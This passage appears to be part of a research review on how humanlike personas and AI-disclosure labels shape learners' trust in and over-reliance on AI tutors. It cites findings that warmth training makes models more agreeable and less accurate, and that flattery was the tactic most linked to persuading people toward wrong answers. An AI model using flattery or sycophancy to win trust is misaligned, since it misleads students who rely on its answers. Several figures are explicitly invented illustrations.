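In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found a similar split between kinds of belief. They asked 410 people which mental states a language model has, then let them revise their choices in a task after seeing a model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, took less, if anything. The study compared people and did not vary the model's presentation, but it counts against the idea that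 a student who half-believes Dr Marsh has feelings will copy her answers for that reason.

A human manner can even lower reliance when it includes doubt. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of a search engine built on a language model, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced both people's trust and their agreement with its answers. They also cite work in which people relied less on models that imitated their own dialect or social group's way of speaking. But in another study they cite, warmth made people more likely to accept AI answers, mainly when they were unsure. Students are often unsure, so this last finding should concern tutor designers most.

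Training a language model to show surface-level warmth can also make it less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user, according to research that Yazan and colleagues cite. In every comparison so far, the persona and the neutral agent have been assumed to be equally reliable. If a company makes its tutor friendly by retraining the model, Dr Marsh could be wrong more often than the text box, and the same trust in her would be less justified.

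### Why the reviews disagree

Summaries of this literature tend to be more positive than the recent experiments. Mao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 65 articles that associated both anthropomorphism and system performance with trust in AI. Reani and colleagues cite another that found a robust positive effect on trust in robots. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies of humanlike robots with about 6,000 participants. They found a positive effect overall, mostly on how people perceived the robots, but none on task performance.

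Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reached a more doubtful conclusion. They screened 1,565 articles published from 2023 to mid-2025 and kept 33 that tested how a design feature affects trust. Only five concerned anthropomorphism, and their results were mixed. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance did not change trusting behaviour. In another, humanlike explanations produced no more trust than other explanations. In a third, presenting the adviser as human affected whether people took the advice, but only when the researchers controlled for perceived competence.

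Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure how humanlike people perceive an assistant to be, while others vary its design. Among the five, the clearest positive result came from a survey of voice assistant users, in which those who saw their assistant as more humanlike credited it with more integrity. The experiments that varied the design found either no effect or one that depended on conditions. Reani and colleagues found both patterns in the same participants. Perceived human-likeness correlated strongly with trust, but the humanlike cues had no reliable effect. A meta-analysis that pools correlations with experiments will therefore look more favourable to personas than a review of the experiments alone.

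How the experiments measured trust matters too. Of the 33 studies, 24 relied only on what people said about their trust, and just seven recorded behaviour. The comparison version also differs between experiments.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Name tested separately? | Comparison version | Trust ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz, Heafner and Epley | Name, gender and voice together | No | Unnamed self-driving car | Higher | Signs of more trust |
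| Cohn and colleagues | Speech; "I" or "the system" | No name used | Text, "the system" | Accuracy rated higher with speech | Not measured |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence and empathy | No name used | Minimal level of each | Higher with warmth, much higher with competence | Not measured |
| Reani and colleagues | Name, photograph and style | Yes | Machine-like on all three | No reliable change | Not measured |
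| Yazan and colleagues | Warm style; personal references | No name used | Neutral assistant | No reliable change | No detectable change in decisions |
| Langevin and colleagues | Name, portrait, role and wording together | No | Same facts, no persona | Slightly higher for the doctor | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Photograph, name and "I" together | No | AI with a humanlike face | Not reported for the two AI versions | Not measured |
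| Ouyang and colleagues | Portrait; sympathetic phrases | No name used | Abstract icon | Much higher | Not measured |

The effect of a photograph on trust depended heavily on the experiment's design. A photograph made no reliable difference in Reani and colleagues' finance experiment but a very large one in Ouyang and colleagues' Shenzhen experiment. Each Shenzhen student saw all 18 screens, which differed only in the face and the wording, so students could easily guess the purpose and could hardly avoid comparing the screens. Each person in the finance experiment talked to only one chatbot. A student on a real course also usually meets one version of a tutor, so the finance result is the better guide.

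The choice of comparison can make a persona's effect look smaller or larger. The plain triage AI still had a humanlike face, which should shrink the apparent effect, while a chatbot instructed to be as cold as possible should enlarge it.

Only one row isolates the effect of a name, "David". None of these experiments varied a professional title while holding the name, face and wording constant. A title is the cue with the strongest theoretical case for raising trust in a tutor's competence, and the closest test of it here is the comparison between Ebony the doctor and Ebony the survivor.

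## What changes when people are told that the agent is software?

Students who are told that Dr Marsh is software are in the same position as the participants in the original CASA experiments, who knew that they were using a computer, so the theory still applies when the persona is labelled "AI". It would be supported if learners responded more socially to a labelled persona than to a labelled text box. Evidence that they responded socially only while they suspected that a person was typing would count against it.

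Some researchers tell every participant that the agent is software and vary how humanlike it is, which tests whether a persona effect persists after disclosure. Others keep the agent the same and vary what they tell participants about it, which tests the effect of the disclosure itself.

### Four things a learner can be told

Disclosure usually means one sentence, such as "You are talking to an AI". A school could also tell students other things, each of which they could use differently.

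| What the school tells students | Invented example | What students gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is software | "Dr Marsh is an AI tutor" on the opening screen | They stop believing that a person is replying, if they did |
| The same fact, repeated during use | The line reappears after every tenth answer | They remember it while they work |
| How such systems work | A lesson on how language models produce text | They may expect certain kinds of mistake |
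| How often this one errs | "Dr Marsh got 72 of 100 test cases right" | They have a figure to set their trust by |

A tool's reliability depends on its error rate, which students can't learn from being told that it is software. In the rheumatology trial, GPT-4o did far worse on the arthritis case than overall, although the label "this is an AI" applies equally to both. Such a label might raise or lower a student's trust, but it could only bring that trust closer to the tool's actual reliability by luck.

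In theory, reminders during a session should work better than a label on the opening screen, because under both theories people can know that a machine is a machine and not use that knowledge at the time. A reminder gives students the fact when they might need it.

### Personas that people know are software

The largest test of a disclosed persona comes from Google Research. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o. They told everyone that it was a chatbot and instructed GPT-4o never to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious.

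The question itself probably influenced the second figure. Fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness when asked to explain in their own words what had or had not seemed human. They mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation, the chatbot's grasp of their point of view, and the speed of its replies. A neutral text box running the same model also has the first two.

Ratings of human-likeness rose with age, peaked at about 48 based on the published coefficients, and then fell. That peak is within the age band that showed the strongest social responses to computers in the preprint on generations. If both results hold, a tutor that people have been told is software will seem more like a person to many supervisors than to their students.

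For the second study, the researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and again told them that they were talking to a language model. They varied two bundles of cues:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had the name Alex (or a local equivalent), a human emoji, colloquial wording, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and gave quick, even, neutral replies.
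- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, and it asked friendly follow-up questions. The other version kept to facts and the task.

People rated the chatbot with both bundles of humanlike features, design and sociability, as more humanlike than the one with neither, by 0.386 points on a five-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. The design bundle alone added 0.204 points and the sociability bundle alone added 0.181, which together almost exactly equal the combined effect. The social response here therefore grew as humanlike features were added. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some levelling off, but they count against the idea that a fluent chatbot already triggers the full response.

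The persona did not reliably change ratings of the chatbot's competence or intelligence. To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, convertible into money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and could return any number of them. Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002). An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, put this one within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. Self-reported trust did not rise reliably across the whole sample either.

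These results rule out a large effect on the money people entrusted, but not a small one. The effect of 0.08 standard deviations in the earlier invented calculation would be well within the range they leave open. Users also sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot (*d* = 0.25). A student who talks to the tutor for longer sees more of its answers, including wrong ones, so a persona could increase the number of errors students accept without changing how readily they accept each answer.

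Trust in the game also differs from trust in a tutor. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so participants who sent it points were betting on its generosity, whereas a student who copies a diagnosis is betting that the tutor is right. The conversations lasted four or five minutes and covered everyday topics such as food, and the researchers warn that medical advice may be different. The cues were presented together, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the name "Alex" contributed.

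A limitation that matters more for CASA is that the study excluded 1,212 people, most of them for failing an attention check, to reach its 2,400 participants. This is normal practice, but it removes the inattentive people in whom CASA predicts the strongest social responses.

The fully humanlike version seemed reliably more human to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilian participants said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more. Japanese participants said they trusted the chatbot less when it had the humanlike design without the sociable manner, and were less inclined to use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

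I would treat these differences as leads for further testing. Each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations but not one much smaller. The researchers compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries. Of those 108 comparisons, about five would reach significance by chance even if the persona had no effect. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. Still, students from different countries in the same class could react to Dr Marsh in opposite ways, and the average effect could be zero.

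### Health advice from a labelled presenter

Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, studied a topic closer to medicine. They showed 536 people in China a video about sleep problems with a computer-generated female presenter. Both versions gave the same advice and displayed an "AI-generated" label throughout. One presenter looked nearly photographic, gestured, greeted viewers and introduced herself as an AI. The other was a stylised figure who stood with her arms at her sides. Both spoke aloud, so the experiment compares a strong persona with a weaker one, not with a neutral agent.

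The more humanlike presenter raised social presence by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for an agent with a permanent AI label. Its effect on trust in the information is less clear. Huo and colleagues report a nonsignificant direct effect of −0.041 (95% CI −0.196 to 0.114) and a significant indirect effect of 0.203, through social presence and then the presenter's credibility.

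The direct effect excludes any influence of the persona on trust that passes through presence and credibility, so it does not show that the persona left trust unchanged. A school would want the overall difference in trust between the two groups, because that is the effect on trust that random assignment can establish. The path analysis divides this difference into parts, which suggest that trust was slightly higher with the more humanlike presenter, though the figures are not fully consistent. The three links in the path multiply to 0.12, not the 0.203 given for the whole path, so the links and the whole path were evidently calculated on different scales or from different models.

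The indirect effect also doesn't show that presence caused the trust. Huo and colleagues randomly assigned only the presenter, then measured presence, credibility and trust in one questionnaire after the video. Suppose some viewers like AI in general and rate it highly on everything. Presence and trust will then be correlated, even if making a presenter feel more present does nothing for trust. The analysis multiplies the presenter's real effect on presence by this misleading correlation, which produces a positive indirect effect. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who found the advice sensible might think better of the presenter.

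Huo and colleagues say their design cannot establish whether credibility comes before trust. To test whether credibility affects trust, researchers would have to vary the presenter's credibility separately, for instance by adding or removing a qualification, and measure whether trust changed.

As predicted, people who know that an agent is software still find it more humanlike, and feel more in its company, when it looks and talks more like a person. But in the larger experiment, the persona did not have the predicted effect on how competent people thought the agent was or how much money they entrusted. Huo's participants may have trusted the advice slightly more. Neither team planted any errors, so neither study tested over-reliance.

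Both teams told everyone that the agent was software, so neither can show what effect disclosure had. Huo and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies persona strength and disclosure independently. Without such an experiment, the evidence on disclosure comes from experiments that changed only the label.

### Changing only the label

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 psychology students a mock job interview. All of them heard the same ten recorded questions in a filtered voice that could pass for a person or a machine. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a person in another laboratory and the other half that it was an AI program. At the end, the interviewer accepted or rejected each student on a schedule set in advance.

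Students smiled on 13% of questions with the "human" and 8% with the "computer". They filled silences with further talk on 47% of questions with the "human" and 28% with the "computer". Under the strongest version of CASA, the label should have made little difference. But the researchers coded fifteen behaviours and dropped thirteen, eight of them for lack of statistical power, so these two results may exaggerate how much the label matters.

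The label did not reliably change ratings of the interviewer's expertise, but the test had less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect. Students did rate the computer's expertise lower when it rejected them (2.75 out of 7) than when it accepted them (4.05). Students who have just seen their marks are therefore poor judges of an AI examiner's competence, whatever it is called.

Another experiment shows that telling people they are talking to a computer can make them more open. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had adults talk about their health and mood with an on-screen interviewer that nodded, smiled and offered sympathy. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a person in another room controlled it. Independently of this, they varied whether it was actually automated or controlled by a person.

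People who believed that the interviewer was automated were less afraid of being judged and tried less hard to make a good impression. The difference in fear of being judged is about 0.4 standard deviations when calculated from the test statistic, though the paper gives 0.75. Whether a person or software actually controlled the interviewer had no detectable effect on either measure. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that people also showed more intense sadness on their faces when they thought that no person was watching.

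The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed 154 or fewer, partly because they excluded everyone who misremembered who controlled the interviewer. They did not measure trust. Participants who thought the interviewer was automated rated the system as slightly easier to use, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

The result suggests a benefit for clinical training, since students who know that the tutor is software may be more willing to ask a basic question or admit that they have never heard of a disease. But the same lack of embarrassment might lead them to ask the tutor when they would otherwise have asked a consultant. Disclosure would then increase their reliance on the tutor without making them think it more accurate. This is conjecture, because the participants were answering questions, not seeking advice.

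### Does a label change what people believe?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to read an argument, written by GPT-4o, for a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that the author was "an expert AI model", others were told that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

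Reading the argument raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, the rise was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% confidence interval: 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger), so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the argument's effect. The label also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the argument was. People did not simply miss the label, because 94.6% of those shown it believed it.

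Older people were an exception and moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues also called the model an expert, which may have offset any distrust of AI. The label might have had a larger effect if it had said only "AI-generated".

A study of health information suggests the opposite. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to health questions, written by either professionals or a language model, and labelled some of each "human" and some "AI". People trusted answers labelled "human" more, whoever had written them. They also trusted the language model's answers more than the professionals'. Accurate labels would therefore have reduced trust in the language model's answers, which people otherwise trusted more.

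Differences in study design probably explain some of the disagreement. Sun's participants each saw both labels and could compare them, while Gallegos's participants each saw at most one. Gallegos's design is closer to the situation of a student with a single tutor, but Sun's subject matter is closer to medicine, and people may care more about who is speaking when their health is at stake.

A label can also change people's opinion of a source without changing how they respond to its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, describes one in which people rated the source as less competent when they learned that an AI had written the advice. Their view of the advice and their intention to use it stayed the same. A school that tested its disclosure by asking students how competent the tutor was might wrongly conclude that they had become more careful.

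All these experiments compare software with a human author or interviewer, or with no stated source. That comparison suits a website where readers do not know who wrote the text. In Gallegos's unlabelled group, 39% thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Students who log in to an AI tutor mostly know what it is, so a label gives them no new information. The effects in these studies are therefore probably an upper limit on the effect of labelling Dr Marsh as software. The exceptions would be a tool that hides that it is software, or an online clinic in which some patients are actors and others are software.

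### Reminders

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in an opinion paper that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human may be ineffective or harmful. Policies that require these reminders assume that people forget. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the two researchers reason that many users deliberately seek out a chatbot for conversation and already know what it is, and that a reminder might deepen the distress of those who are isolated.

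Their concern is emotional dependence, which is a different problem from believing a wrong diagnosis. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and most tutoring is less emotional. Practising on a simulated patient who describes a bereavement is a harder case, because a reminder would also interrupt the exercise.

The argument rests on what users already know, but if social responses are habits, a reminder might work even though it tells people nothing new. Only an experiment that varies the reminder can decide between these views, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not present one. Huo's video comes closest to a continuous reminder because it displayed "AI-generated" throughout, and social presence still rose sharply with the more humanlike presenter. The label may have weakened the response without removing it, but every viewer saw it, so there was no unlabelled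 group for comparison.

### Teaching people how the models work

Students can learn more from a lesson than from a label. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos of about five minutes each. One explained how a language model generates text, one described the tasks it suits, and one presented it as a possible companion with intentions. They based the videos on Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its mechanism, its purpose, or its supposed beliefs and desires.

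In the first study, 470 Americans watched one of the videos or none. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental abilities and rated them as more humanlike (2.62 against 2.15 out of 7). Yet they trusted the models' output the least of the four groups (4.31), while those who saw the tool video trusted it the most (4.77). The persona prediction would suggest the reverse. The machine heuristic fits these results better, although the tool video also told people what the models are good at, which is a sensible reason to trust them.

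The video about mechanism did not reduce the mental abilities that people attributed to the models, compared with no video. Epley's theory predicts a reduction, but five minutes of explanation was apparently not enough. Ratings were already low without the video, at 2.44 out of 7, so they had limited room to fall.

The second study tested reliance. After the same videos, 604 people answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question they saw an answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so some correct answers were self-contradictory and some wrong ones were not.

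People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time. They agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers had chosen questions that most people could not answer, and some of the right answers may have seemed implausible. None of the videos changed overall agreement, which stayed between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups.

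The machine video seems to have made people more alert to a fault they could see without knowing the subject. Someone who reads that a dive site is open and then that diving there is banned needs no expertise to be suspicious. Catching a coherent wrong answer, like the juvenile arthritis diagnosis, takes some knowledge of the subject.

Undergraduates using AI on programming problems show the same dependence on subject knowledge. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students with more programming knowledge relied on AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), while those who trusted it more tended to over-rely on it. Knowing the subject of the questions protected them, and a student learning rheumatology lacks the equivalent knowledge. Students were also partly aware of their own over-reliance (a correlation of 0.355), so asking them to predict when they will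 over-rely on the AI might help. The sample was only about 50 people, judging by the reported statistics.

Lessons meant to change how students use language models have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint whose title reports that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both findings could be right, since a student may use the model more thoughtfully and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

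A lesson that only made students more suspicious would also have a drawback. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, and better when it was right. Whether a general warning about AI helped students would therefore depend on how often the tutor was right, as the effect of the persona did in the invented example.

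## Does a persona make people slower to notice the system's errors?

Most of the persona experiments so far held the system's accuracy constant or used a task with no right answer. They could show that a name or a warm manner raises trust, but not whether trust stays high once the system starts to fail. To test that, an experiment has to vary both presentation and accuracy and check whether the effect of one depends on the other (an interaction).

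The invented figures below show how often students might follow a tutor's suggestions when the tutor is usually right and when it is right only half the time.

| Version | Tutor right 90% of the time | Tutor right 50% of the time | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Persona that adds trust everywhere | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Persona that dulls the response to errors | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

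A persona that raises trust regardless of how reliable the tutor is makes students follow the tutor more often, but they still react to its decline as much as they would with the text box. A persona that weakens this reaction would look harmless in an experiment with a good tutor, because students follow it exactly as often as the neutral agent and the harm appears only when the tutor gets worse.

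Interactions are also harder to detect. If researchers split people evenly between the four conditions, their estimate of the difference between two falls is twice as uncertain as their estimate of the persona's average effect, so they need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

### Trust resilience

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people treat machines socially, as CASA predicts, or respond to them differently from how they respond to people, as theories of automation hold. Participants received scripted advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the researchers tracked their trust as the advice gradually became less reliable.

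Trust in the more humanlike agents was more resistant to breakdown, which De Visser and colleagues called trust resilience. The effect was larger when people were more uncertain, as students asking a tutor for help usually are. But the differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents also tried to repair trust as people do. An agent's behaviour after a mistake may therefore matter as much as its appearance, and even a text-only tool can behave this way, for example by apologising.

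The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so people whose trust held up trusted the adviser for longer than its reliability warranted. Resilient trust is helpful when a good tutor performs badly for a short time.

The measure also doesn't show whether a student still trusts Dr Marsh because they missed her mistakes or because they noticed and forgave them. A teacher would want to know which, because a student who forgives an error at least knows that the answer was wrong. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a 2025 study of how trust recovers after AI doctors fail, cites earlier work in which humanlike features made a chatbot seem more honest, and customers were more willing to forgive it.

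The follow-up study closest to a teaching setting did not find the effect. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) repeated the experiment as a vocabulary lesson. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%.

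Trust fell differently across the agents, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them. Sixty people is a small sample for detecting an interaction, although having 96 words each partly makes up for this. Everyone also met all four agents, which invites comparison and usually exaggerates the effect of appearance, so the weak result counts slightly more against the idea of resilience.

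### Looks, manners and wrong advice

Appearance should arguably make no difference to how well people use a machine, because a face carries no information about how often the machine is right and so cannot help anyone predict when to rely on it. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* builds a model on this reasoning and compares a realistic picture of a humanoid robot with a picture of a disembodied camera eye. The model predicts that people may rate the humanoid as more trustworthy, but will use its advice no more or less accurately. The paper concludes that meaningful communication helps people calibrate their trust, but superficial anthropomorphism does not.

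The weak point in the argument is that people do use uninformative cues, which is the worry about personas. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski) varied an agent's reliability and attractiveness. It found that reliability was no more important than attractiveness, and ratings of trust and perceived accuracy suggested that attractiveness might even matter more. If an attractive face can make a tutor seem more accurate than it is, students might misjudge its record even after seeing it.

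Those were ratings, however, and did not measure how far people were misled. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis with two experiments, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's appearance did not change how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to how much they trusted the source. People can apparently dislike or distrust a robot and still be misled by its mistakes.

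*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous images. The agents advising them introduced themselves as fallible, then disagreed with them at random about half the time, so relying on the advice was never justified. People changed their minds very often, whatever the agent looked like. Humanlike social interaction raised trust modestly, and physical resemblance to a human had little effect. The persona therefore added only a little to an over-reliance that was already large.

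Two experiments that varied both humanlike design and reliability found that the two interact, but their results point in different directions. In *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) had people work with a human teammate and an AI teammate to judge pictures from Google Maps. Humanlike design could raise trust in the AI, but the gain depended on how reliable the AI was, and Bailey warns of overtrust when an unreliable system has humanlike cues.

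By contrast, Mücksch, Papen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me If You Can*, found that errors damaged trust in a "digital human", a highly humanlike AI agent, more than trust in a point-and-click menu, as expectation violation predicts. People had trusted the digital human more while it made no mistakes. The result needs some caution, because trust that starts higher has more room to drop, and can drop more yet end at the same level. The menu is also a poor stand-in for a neutral agent, since it lacks conversation as well as a face.

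The difference between this result and trust resilience may come from how easily people can see the errors. Customers can see when a service agent gets a request wrong, but when advice on uncertain questions slowly gets worse, people can't be sure it is wrong. De Visser's finding that uncertainty magnified resilience fits this explanation. If it is right, students would trust Dr Marsh less after an obvious blunder but miss a plausible misdiagnosis. The vocabulary experiment counts against it, since guessing foreign words is uncertain too.

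The closest test with a chatbot and planted errors is a 2025 experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin. It is included in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) of how people respond to AI errors. People took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed invented answers with correct ones, and the researchers varied how polite it was. According to the title of the experiment's paper, politeness reduced people's susceptibility to the invented answers. This is the opposite of what the over-trust prediction implies, at least for the chatbot's manner.

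Pak and colleagues also used signal detection analysis, which separates how well people tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) from how readily they accept any answer (bias). Sensitivity is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers after each rate is converted to a z-score. In the invented example from the start of this report, sensitivity falls only from 1.53 with the neutral agent to 1.39 with the persona, because the persona mostly makes students more ready to accept any answer. A school would respond differently to a bias than to a loss of sensitivity, because prompting students to be warier could correct a bias without more rheumatology teaching.

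### Tracking accuracy with no persona

To tell whether a persona makes people slower to notice that a system is often wrong, we need to know how well they notice it without one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments with a conversational adviser that had no name, face or title.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had chosen. The advisor established its track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, never or, in some versions, half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed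 with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the strictest. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. They randomly assigned some students to learn the correct answer after each conversation.

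With this feedback, 67% of students gave in to an adviser that had been right four times, and 21% to one that had been wrong four times. Among students who never saw the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

All four percentages count students who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so they don't measure sensible trust. "Right" and "wrong" describe only the adviser's earlier record. Feedback therefore made students less likely to give in to an adviser with a bad record and more likely to give in to one with a good record. When the adviser's record was perfect, 67% gave in with feedback and 38% without it, a gap of about three standard errors in groups of roughly 50.

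Students with feedback had reason to defer to the adviser on a third answer, because they had just watched it correct two they had been sure of. The danger is that a tool with a good record will handle a case badly, as GPT-4o did with the arthritis patient, and users who have learned to trust it will follow its advice. Something similar happened to the radiologists after the first ten suggestions they received were all correct.

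The other experiments with GPT-4.5 show how much these rates depend on the question. In the first two, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the adviser was wrong about half the time.

| Last question | Feedback after each question? | Gave in after a perfect record | Gave in after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
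| Sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Sure and correct, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Sure and correct, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The hints replaced the conversation with a single message giving the adviser's answer without reasons. Overall, 17% of students gave in to a hint and 42% to a conversation. The hint carried the label "The LLM Assistant", so students were following software in both cases, and the higher rate came from the chance to argue.

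Even without feedback, people noticed the errors to some extent. In the second experiment, they gave in to the adviser that had always been wrong as often as to the one that had always been right. But in a survey afterwards, they said the always-wrong adviser had been incorrect more often (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7).

People's prior knowledge protected them in some cases. At the start of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, people discussed questions they had felt sure about. When the adviser disagreed with them, they gave in 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, they were no more likely to give in when it was right than when it was wrong, and these are the kind students mostly bring to a tutor.

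### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-5 with advice from other participants, again without telling people which they were getting. Every decision-maker received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on language models tends to start high and fall with evidence of errors, and that a good record does little to increase it.

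People who talked to the language model followed it more than others followed a real person, even though 94% of them recognised it as AI. This doesn't fit well with the idea that software gains trust by seeming human. The nine who took it for a human gave in more often (89% against 69%), but that is too few people to show anything. The comparison with human advisers also doesn't isolate the effect of being human, because those advisers had no special knowledge, often had to defend answers they had themselves rejected, and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the model's.

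A good record also made only the language model more persuasive. On the last question, people gave in to it 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. If a persona led students to treat software more like a person, they might pay *less* attention to its record, which would be the dulled response described earlier. This is conjecture, since weak arguments from the human advisers could also explain the difference.

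Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the advisers' strategy most closely linked with success, much as the Stanford research found that people preferred computers that flattered them. The link is a correlation, and an adviser may praise people who are already starting to agree. Still, the "neutral" adviser in these experiments was free to flatter, so removing a name and portrait does not remove every social cue.

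### Judging medical advice and using it

People did much better in a study that asked them directly whether medical advice was accurate. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a feverish child. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Some answers sounded confident and others tentative, and about half carried a disclaimer.

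On average, participants judged the accurate advice to be accurate in 75% of responses and the inaccurate advice to be accurate in 23%. They rated their trust in the inaccurate advice about two points lower out of seven. They were best at spotting errors about heartburn, the most familiar complaint, where only 11% believed the inaccurate advice, compared with 27% for chest pain and 36% for headache with disturbed vision.

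Tone made little difference. People tended to hear the chatbot as confident even when it hedged, so they may not notice when it is being cautious. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

These findings are weak evidence about cause. The researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. They also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check, and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The finding about tone, which is the closest to a persona effect, is the weakest, because five inaccurate answers provide little evidence on whether a confident manner hid errors better than a tentative one.

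Being asked "Is this advice accurate?" probably also helped people spot errors, because it prompted them to look for mistakes. Someone using a chatbot is trying to get something done. This distinction is central to Blanchard and colleagues' review of organisation-backed advisers, meaning chatbots that an airline, hospital or school offers as its own. They note that people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them. A medical school's tutor is an organisation-backed adviser whether or not it has a name like Dr Marsh.

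The review distinguishes reliance from scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking, and verification, which is checking it. Studies tend to merge the three. A student can be sceptical without checking, or check and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism, so researchers often have to guess why reliance changes. A persona might affect any of the three. A student who likes Dr Marsh may never doubt her, or may doubt her but feel that looking up the answer is unnecessary or even a little rude.

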